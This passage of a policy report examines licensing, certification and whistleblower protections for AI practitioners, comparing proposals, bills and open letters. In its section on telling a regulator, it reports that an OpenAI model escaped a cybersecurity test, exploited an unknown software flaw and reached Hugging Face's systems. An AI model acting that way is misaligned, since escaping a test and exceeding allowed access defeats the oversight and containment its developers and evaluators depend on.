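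Licensed engineers could also face malpractice claims, which courts judge differently from ordinary negligence claims. In a negligence case, a court can decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In 1932, for example, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug companies supplied radios. In a malpractice case, the usual test is what competent members of the profession customarily do, and the court relies on other experts to describe those customs. Sharma thinks this test would protect careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work. Malpractice liability would also give engineers a reason to refuse an order, because obeying it might be malpractice.

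A standard based on custom can also protect bad customs. The UK AI Security Institute's testers gave Claude live internet access because that was their standard practice. If other testers did the same, the Institute's testers would have had a good defence to a malpractice claim, though perhaps not under the rule applied to the tugs. Sharma's scheme therefore depends on the board writing standards better than industry custom.

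In a 2021 letter to the US government's standards agency, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) recommended that AI projects include a licensed engineer, or someone with a comparable credential, with authority to approve or reject the project's methods. By September 2023, NSPE wanted everyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with "a direct impact on public safety" to meet the standards of engineering licensure. It has since added people who deploy such AI, which would probably include the hospital data scientist. The proposal might not cover the people who built the model she uses. A general-purpose model mostly does harm through how other people use it, so its developers could argue that their impact is indirect.

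*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new profession of "AI architects". The law would require an architect to sign off certain AI systems at each stage, from the data to deployment, but most developers wouldn't need to become architects. According to the paper, Ireland has 229 regulated professions and requires 69 of them to carry insurance against their own mistakes, all in fields where a mistake can damage someone's health, safety or rights. AI clearly meets that test, but the test is broad enough to include estate agents.

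| Proposal | Who needs the credential | What it requires | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed AI engineers (Sharma) | Engineers who build commercial AI | Following the profession's standards | Fines, suspension, loss of the licence, malpractice claims |
| A responsible person on each project (NSPE, 2021) | One licensed or certified person | Approving or rejecting the project's methods | Presumably those of the body that issued the credential |
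| Licensing for safety-related AI (NSPE, current) | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees it | Meeting engineers' licensing standards | Presumably loss of the licence |
| AI architects (NiFhaolain and colleagues) | Whoever signs off certain systems | Checking each stage and explaining the system to others | Removal from the register, negligence claims |

### Certificates already on offer

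Practitioners can already get certified. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies people as "AI governance professionals" if they pass an exam on laws, standards and the management of AI risk. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a credential in auditing AI to people who already have an auditing qualification. Amazon and Google certify people who can build machine learning systems on their cloud platforms. In Britain, BCS keeps a register of chartered IT professionals, and several societies have agreed on a common standard for data scientists.

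These credentials may help a hospital that is hiring its first data scientist and has nobody who can judge the candidates. They would help a frontier developer less, because it can judge its own applicants. The training engineer would not learn from any of these exams which text her penalty covers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who hold such certificates build safer systems. As NiFhaolain and colleagues point out, chartered status in IT also has no legal force, so someone who loses it can keep working.

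Canada has tried something in between. It has reserved the title "software engineer" for licensed people without controlling the work in the same way, so a company could hire an unlicensed person for the same job and call them a developer. Alberta dropped the restriction for technology workers in 2023.

### A release with 4,000 contributors

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model, and 4,000 people have contributed to it, including data workers and testers employed elsewhere.

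Under Sharma's scheme, each licensed engineer would answer for their own decisions, and nobody would have to sign for the whole model. The number of licences would depend on how the board defined the profession. Sharma thinks training models must count as AI engineering but lets the board decide whether compiling data and testing do too. If the board left those out, neither the curator who decides what a filter removes nor the tester who accidentally connects a model to the internet would need a licence. The exemption for research laboratories could also cause trouble, because a frontier company might call most of its work research until a product went on sale, even though the 2026 testing incidents caused harm without a product.

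An AI architect, or NSPE's responsible person, would have to sign for much more than their own work. Spending 15 minutes with each of 4,000 contributors would take 1,000 hours, over half a working year, and by then the company would have changed the model. So the architect would have to check a sample of the work. If the training run included 500 changes to the scoring and one of them penalised the wrong text, checking 50 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it. It would make more sense to check that the monitoring team sees every change before it takes effect, and the signature would then certify the company's process more than the model.

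People already sign for things that are too large to check completely. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' accounts, and many ask the managers below them to certify their own parts first. Outside auditors then test a sample of transactions. This works tolerably well because accounting has detailed rules and most transactions resemble many others. A model's dangerous ability, however, might appear only in a test that nobody has thought of. An architect could honestly certify that the company had run certain tests and explain what they couldn't show. That would be useful, but the architect would be promising much less than an engineer of record does about a bridge.

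All these proposals would help people refuse, and the architect would be in the strongest position to do so. NiFhaolain and colleagues would put the architect's professional duty above the employer's orders and make it unlawful to dismiss someone for carrying it out. A company could still choose a less strict architect next time, unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

A licensed engineer's refusal would be most effective when the profession had banned the act. Sharma gives the example that if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta couldn't make its engineers do it. This partly solves the problem that employers can replace engineers who refuse, since a licensed replacement would have to refuse too. But a ban doesn't help an engineer who is only uneasy about a test result, because she has no rule to cite and her replacement may not share her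 concern.

### Whether there is anything to examine

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) writes that legal scholars who think AI builders owe special duties to the public disagree about what those duties are. For now, Choi would prefer strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause even if they weren't careless. Malpractice liability could come later, for the parts of the work that depend on judgement and on which experts still disagree.

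Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because its members would then have to write some. Psychiatrists also disagree with one another, and doctors don't always know why the drugs they prescribe work, but thousands of people still spent six years on the fifth edition of the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. ChatGPT didn't exist six years ago, so an AI manual that took as long to write would be badly out of date before it could be used in an exam.

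Agreeing on a minimum would be much faster. Practitioners could probably agree this year that testers should check from inside a test environment whether that environment can reach the internet, and that anyone who fine-tunes a model should recheck its safeguards. But a minimum that short hardly needs a licensing board, because employers or their regulators could enforce it.

### Work that crosses borders

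A frontier company may employ people in California, London and Bangalore, and an American licensing board would have little authority over those in London and Bangalore. The law could still require a licensed person to sign off on a model before the company sells it in the United States, much as states require a locally licensed professional to seal building plans drawn elsewhere.

Open-weight models are harder because anyone can download one without buying anything. If the developer is abroad, perhaps no licensed person worked on it. NiFhaolain and colleagues would also require an architect for deployment, so a hospital would need one before using the model. That would add a check where there was none, at some cost to small hospitals, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who downloaded the same weights.

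### Who gains from a licence, and who takes the blame

Economists have long suspected that licensing does more for people who already have licences than for their customers. A 2015 White House report found that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16% and that most studies found no improvement in quality. When American states began to require accountants to study for an extra year, John Barrios found that fewer people entered the profession and that those who did were no better by the measures available. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers on a website for hiring home repair workers cared far more about prices and reviews than about licences. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

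Some licensing laws have saved lives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Expectant mothers couldn't easily judge a midwife's training, and mistakes could kill. Sharma argues similarly for AI, saying that even severe critics of licensing accept it where customers can't judge the quality of the work. Sharma also thinks economists generalise too readily from absurd cases, such as American rules that require cosmetologists to train for, on average, ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians.

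The evidence suggests that the details of a licensing scheme matter a great deal. To prevent self-dealing, Sharma would give half the seats on the board to people who don't practise AI engineering, fund the board properly and perhaps have a separate agency handle enforcement. These precautions are sensible. A North Carolina board made up mostly of dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board wasn't immune from competition law.

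Sharma adds that licensing individuals could increase competition, because an engineer could leave with her licence and start a rival company. That might help a little, but the main obstacle to building a frontier model is the cost of computing power. An exam would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer but a burden for a two-person data team at a hospital.

Licensing also means that the public could blame the person who signed off, as happened to the safety driver in the Uber case. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that personal responsibility shouldn't absolve the company. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to put staff in impossible situations.

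This kind of insurance can cover the harm from a misread X-ray but not from a disaster. If a model caused $1 billion of damage and the engineer's policy paid up to $5 million, it would cover at most 0.5% of the damage. Only the company or the government could come close to paying the rest. Suing the engineer might still deter carelessness, but it would do little to compensate the victims.

### When a model does the certified work

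SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024) reports a 2023 study in which GPT-4 scored about 75% on the US Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which may have been a passing score. Current models are much more capable. A supervised exam can still show what a person knows without help, but that person will then use a model at work.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, thinks AI undermines the purpose of licensing. A licence certifies that its holder has sound judgement, which used to be scarce. AI can now produce competent-looking judgements for almost nothing, so it is harder to tell which ones somebody has checked. The law may still require a licensed engineer to sign off a bridge, but it is unclear what the signature means if a model produced most of the analysis. Lovén adds that clients may continue to pay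 the old price for the signature even though the work costs far less.

In the traditional view, AI does not change an engineer's responsibility for their work. The *Advice Note on AI* (2026) from Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, treats a model's output as preliminary material and says that an engineer's authority to sign off work "is personal and cannot be delegated to tools". This makes the engineer responsible but leaves open whether engineers can keep up with the checking.

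Lovén suggests narrower credentials. One would certify that a person can do a particular job with AI, just as a pilot needs a separate rating to fly some aircraft. Another would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they signed. A third would certify the whole arrangement of people and models instead of a person.

Strict liability would probably make people slow to sign, and it could also make signatures very expensive or attract signers with little to lose. The pilot's rating seems a better example for machine learning to follow, because it covers a specific task and can expire when the task changes. A company could require such a rating for anyone who approves scoring changes written by a model, and the exam could include several changes with a planted fault.

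### Regulating firms or functions

The law could instead put the duty on the company, as it does with medical devices, or on whoever holds a particular job. Britain does both in banking. Since 2016, its banks have had to give each of their most senior functions to a named person approved by the regulators, with a written statement of that person's responsibilities. The banks must also certify every year that certain other staff are fit to do their jobs.

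TSB's failed computer upgrade shows how regulators can hold an individual responsible without letting the company escape. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using them. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on a supplier's assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 they fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had properly examined the supplier's readiness. They did not expect him to have read the code. The bank's fine was about 600 times as large as his.

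At the company with 4,000 contributors, a law like this might name the heads of training, evaluation and release. It wouldn't need an exam or a definition of AI engineering. The head of training would have a strong reason to make sure her engineers knew who relied on the text they were scoring, because she would have to explain herself if they didn't. The law's main weakness is that it wouldn't cover a university researcher or someone fine-tuning an open-weight model at home. A licence might at least cover the researcher if the board dropped Sharma's exemption. The law would also need a regulator with enough staff to approve and question the people named.

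For most practitioners, this looks better than a licence. The case for a personal credential is stronger for those who sign off a release or test a model on the public's behalf, because there are far fewer of them and other people have to take their word for the result.

### The bills before Congress

Lawmakers in Washington are mostly trying to regulate companies and models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

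Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models rather than practitioners, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced one. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent verification organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

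In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues describe no licence, exam or other qualification for the people who build or evaluate models. A regulator could add one later, for example as a condition of approving a verification organisation. The question is urgent because the White House has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

Anthropic's draft bill is also vague about evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that they wouldn't need a licence. They would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but evaluators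 who want to be hired again would still have a reason to give favourable assessments. Commercial review boards in medicine have had the same incentive, and one approved the invented surgical gel.

Supporters of private evaluation expect competition to improve it. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the original FRONTIER Act and called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

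Whether practitioners are licensed or certified, somebody has to decide who is competent to evaluate a frontier model. A written exam would be a poor measure of competence, since a model could probably pass it. A practical exam could ask candidates to evaluate a model on a simulated network with one connection left open to the internet. Candidates could use whatever AI tools they would have at work, and examiners would check whether they found the open connection before starting the evaluation.

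## What can a practitioner do who sees a serious risk?

Suppose an evaluator finds the open connection and reports it, but her manager tells her to run the test anyway. She understands the risk but has no authority to stop the test, and no course or certificate will give her that authority.

Software engineers are often in a similar position. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in 2022 about their ethical concerns with software they had worked on or been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy and advertising.

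What these engineers achieved depended largely on how much of the business their concern called into question. One noticed an error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several cranes had recently had serious accidents, so the company investigated and found a data entry mistake. The same engineer later worked for a client whose software rounded off the locations of houses, which would have denied some owners insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He thought it pointless to tell the founders, because that would in effect mean asking them to close the company.

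Concerns about frontier AI vary in the same way. A penalty that covers the wrong text is like the crane error, because the company wants its monitoring to work and will probably be grateful to hear about the mistake. Live internet access during tests is more like the rounding, because somebody chose it for a reason. An engineer who thinks nobody should be building such models is like the man at the payday lender. So understanding a risk can help even a junior person, but mostly with problems the employer also wants to solve.

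### What stopped them

Money was the most obvious obstacle. People with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, and one interviewee could afford to act because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Immigrants on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. After one engineer raised a concern, a manager told him that the aid sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. People were reluctant to speak up to hostile bosses, and also to friendly ones, whom they didn't want to upset.

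Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot ethical problems isn't enough if they have no power to get them fixed. Their respondents had volunteered to talk about their concerns, so we can't tell from the study how often engineers succeed in getting problems fixed. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. Staff at frontier companies are better paid than most and can find new jobs more easily, which should make objecting less risky, though those on visas may be no more secure. Unease about one's own work seems common. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

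*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article that draws on earlier studies of AI developers, finds that these developers feel responsible for more than their role. But they lack a community that would examine their choices, and many workplaces make it hard to act on their sense of responsibility. A structural engineer who doubts a design can consult other licensed engineers who follow the same code, while a machine learning engineer may have only her own team, which wants to finish the project.

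Developers may also have more power than they think. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. This is compatible with the finding about power, because an engineer may be unable to stop a release and still decide every day what her scoring rewards.

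### Where the law stands

Three sets of rules matter most for people at frontier companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill before the US Congress. The table gives the main protection each offers against retaliation.

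| What the person does | California | European Union | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a concern inside | Some safety staff for catastrophic risks, any employee for breaches of law | Employees, contractors and others, for breaches of the AI Act | Employees and contractors, for breaches of federal law and serious dangers |
| Refuses a task | Only if the task would break the law | Left mainly to national employment law | No explicit protection |
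| Tells a regulator | As for raising a concern inside | As for raising a concern inside | As for raising a concern inside, and also covers telling Congress |
| Speaks publicly | No protection under SB 53 | Under certain conditions | No explicit protection |

### Raising it inside the company

The easiest step is to tell a manager or the team that relies on the work. Describing the problem in terms the company already cares about often helps. One researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that a project to identify faces could lead to surveillance. He told his managers that they didn't have enough staff for it and persuaded them to build something easier, which only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. However, his managers may never have learned that he was worried about surveillance.

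SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, the developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary, unless the report implicates them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

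But the law requires this channel only for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and all other employees, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators removed them in the final amendments. The final law excludes most ordinary practitioners. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition as ambiguous. The training engineer could argue that she manages risk because her scoring affects the monitors, but she would probably be making that argument after losing her job.

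The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to promoting a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and enough independence for the people who assess risk. Another sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Companies should also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks.

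The survey is probably the most useful of these, because it would reach people whose job titles have nothing to do with safety. But the code lists the items as indicators, joined by "and/or", so a company could leave out the survey and still say it had met the commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused.

A channel also does little good if people expect to be fired for using it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody outside the company can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation,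 and that colleagues who stay will decide for themselves whether it was.

Changing the burden of proof would help. Under the US bill, an employee would only have to show that reporting the problem contributed to the dismissal. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. This rule might sometimes protect someone the company had good reason to fire, but the company could use its records to rebut the presumption.

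### Refusing the task

An engineer can refuse openly, ask for different work, or pretend to agree and do the job badly. Several of Widder and colleagues' respondents did the last. One man who had to build a way around spam filters deliberately made it work poorly. That may be harmless with spam, but it is a bad habit to bring to frontier AI, where a deliberately weak component could fail in ways nobody expects. Pretending to agree also leaves managers unaware that anyone objected.

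Asking for different work is safer, though it is easiest for senior people at companies with many projects. One respondent's employer had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. An AI company could have a similar rule for, say, training models to find security flaws.

Open refusal sometimes works. An engineer on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to make it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. He could point to a specific danger to patients. An engineer who refuses to start a training run because of a small chance of disaster years later would find it harder to persuade anyone.

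California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. The US bill doesn't explicitly protect even that. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect people who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. But much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal. The evaluator who won't run a test with the internet connected might have no legal protection unless she can show that running it would be a crime or would breach one of the new safety laws.

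### Telling a regulator

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test, exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government. They think the answer is unclear, because federal protections for private-sector employees mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

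In California, what a practitioner can report depends partly on her job. Covered employees can tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a break-in at one software company probably wouldn't qualify. An engineer who isn't covered would need a breach of the law to report, and she might not know of one.

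This second kind of report is still useful because of the duties SB 53 places on developers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. LawAI notes that because these duties are binding, the law protects any employee who reports a breach. A data curator could therefore have something to report if she knows that a filter no longer works and knows what her company has publicly said about it.

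The penalties are small for companies of this size. Greenberg Traurig says employees can sue for damages and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

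EU law lets more people report, including contractors and the staff of suppliers. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and people don't have to raise a concern with their employer first. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law. Since the AI Act mostly doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, a warning about a test like OpenAI's might not qualify. It is also uncertain how much EU law would help somebody who works in San Francisco.

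The US bill would fill part of this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. But the bill also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues warn that this could give employers an easy defence, because almost any response might look appropriate until a court examined it.

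Gitau and colleagues also identify a gap that would matter to the evaluator with the open connection. If she works for an independent testing organisation that has a partnership with the developer instead of a paid contract, she may be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, and the bill might not protect her if she reported the developer. They would extend the bill's protection to anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

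The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June, two of the senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. By mid-September, a Senate vote to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor had failed 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Negotiators may now work from the committee's version, which would leave out amendments like this one unless someone adds them back.

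None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. SB 53's protections would therefore survive if Congress passed one of them.

### Speaking publicly

Practitioners who go public about a risk can lose much more than their jobs. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on these agreements. Without that coverage, he might well have lost the shares.

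SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press. The legislature's summary lists only the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem as recipients of protected reports. The US bill would stop companies from using a confidentiality agreement against anyone who made a protected report, but it doesn't cover public statements either. EU law protects public statements in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time on a breach the person reported, or when the public is in imminent danger.

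One reason to make going public the last legal resort is that an engineer who publishes the details of a dangerous flaw may help somebody use it. Another is that she may have misunderstood what she saw. But if the law never protects public statements, it relies on regulators to act on the reports they receive. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

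### Signing together

Speaking as a group is usually safer, and staff at AI companies have done so in two prominent open letters about these risks. The first came in June 2024, shortly after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and the second, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026.

| | A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13, six of them anonymous | 1,134 at launch, then 1,171, and later more than 1,300 |
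| Who signed | Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Staff of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Whom they addressed | AI companies | The US government |
| What they wanted | Freedom to criticise their employers and safe ways to report risks | Support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |

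The first letter was riskier to sign. Its signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. SB 53 and the US bill at least partly address the second complaint.

In 2026, AI staff signed a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. A junior engineer could add her name alongside that of the head of her own company. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. They argued that competition makes each company and country unwilling to slow down alone. The company endorsements make the letter weak evidence of courage, but it is fairly good evidence that many people who build these models think their employers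 can't solve the problem by themselves.

The letter may also do more about the race than 13 people could. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft now before Congress, would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which is close to what the signatories wanted. Nobody knows how much the letter influenced the draft. But the letter gives the evaluator no new way to stop a test.

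Groups can put pressure on an employer too. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed thought managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they might lose a large part of their staff. But only two interviewees mentioned unions, and one of them had tried to organise colleagues on his own.

### Leaving, and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

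This is one person's impression of two large workforces, and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. But if Coxon is right about Anthropic, teaching people about the risk doesn't by itself change what a company builds, because the people he described already knew what a course on frontier risk would teach them.

Two colleagues who had stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

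The case for staying is strongest for people like Hubinger and Marks, whose work is meant to reduce the danger. If they left, Anthropic would presumably keep building models with less of that work, or with somebody less able doing it. They can also learn things that nobody outside the company can, and they have shown that employees can criticise it under their own names. If everyone who worries about the risk resigns, the people who remain will be less worried, and fewer of them will notice when a test has an open connection.

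However, staff at every frontier company can tell themselves that a rival would be worse, and they can't all be right. The belief is also convenient for anyone with a high salary and shares in the company. One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues suggested rising into management to change things, then admitted that a person would have to compromise their ideals heavily on the way up.

Coxon had a stronger case for leaving than Hubinger would have had, because he did research on training, which tends to make models more capable. Replacing him may take the company some time, since few people have done that work at two frontier companies. Leaving also made people listen, and his post led two senior colleagues to confirm publicly how worried they were. That probably told outsiders more than another internal memo would have. Some people also think it is wrong to help build something they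 believe could kill everyone, even if their leaving changes nothing.

But resignations have a mixed record. Some projects in Widder and colleagues' study ended when the only capable developer left, while in others the company hired somebody else. Palantir's chief executive said he had lost some of his favourite employees over a contract with US immigration authorities, and the company kept the contract. Nolan notes that several researchers have left AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years, and the companies are still building AI. As models do more of the research, one person's departure will probably slow that research even less.

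Resignations also put more pressure on a company when they happen together. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees resigned on the same day, managers would have to respond. If one resigned every two weeks, it would take almost four years for 100 to leave, and the company could replace each of them along the way. Somebody who expects to leave eventually may therefore achieve more by first finding out who else is thinking about leaving.

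The law gives little help with the decision. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, and the US bill doesn't mention them or visas, so employees who could lose either can't be sure what a successful claim would restore. An engineer who stays could at least decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that her company's own evaluators had opposed, and tell a friend outside the company, who can ask her about it if it happens.
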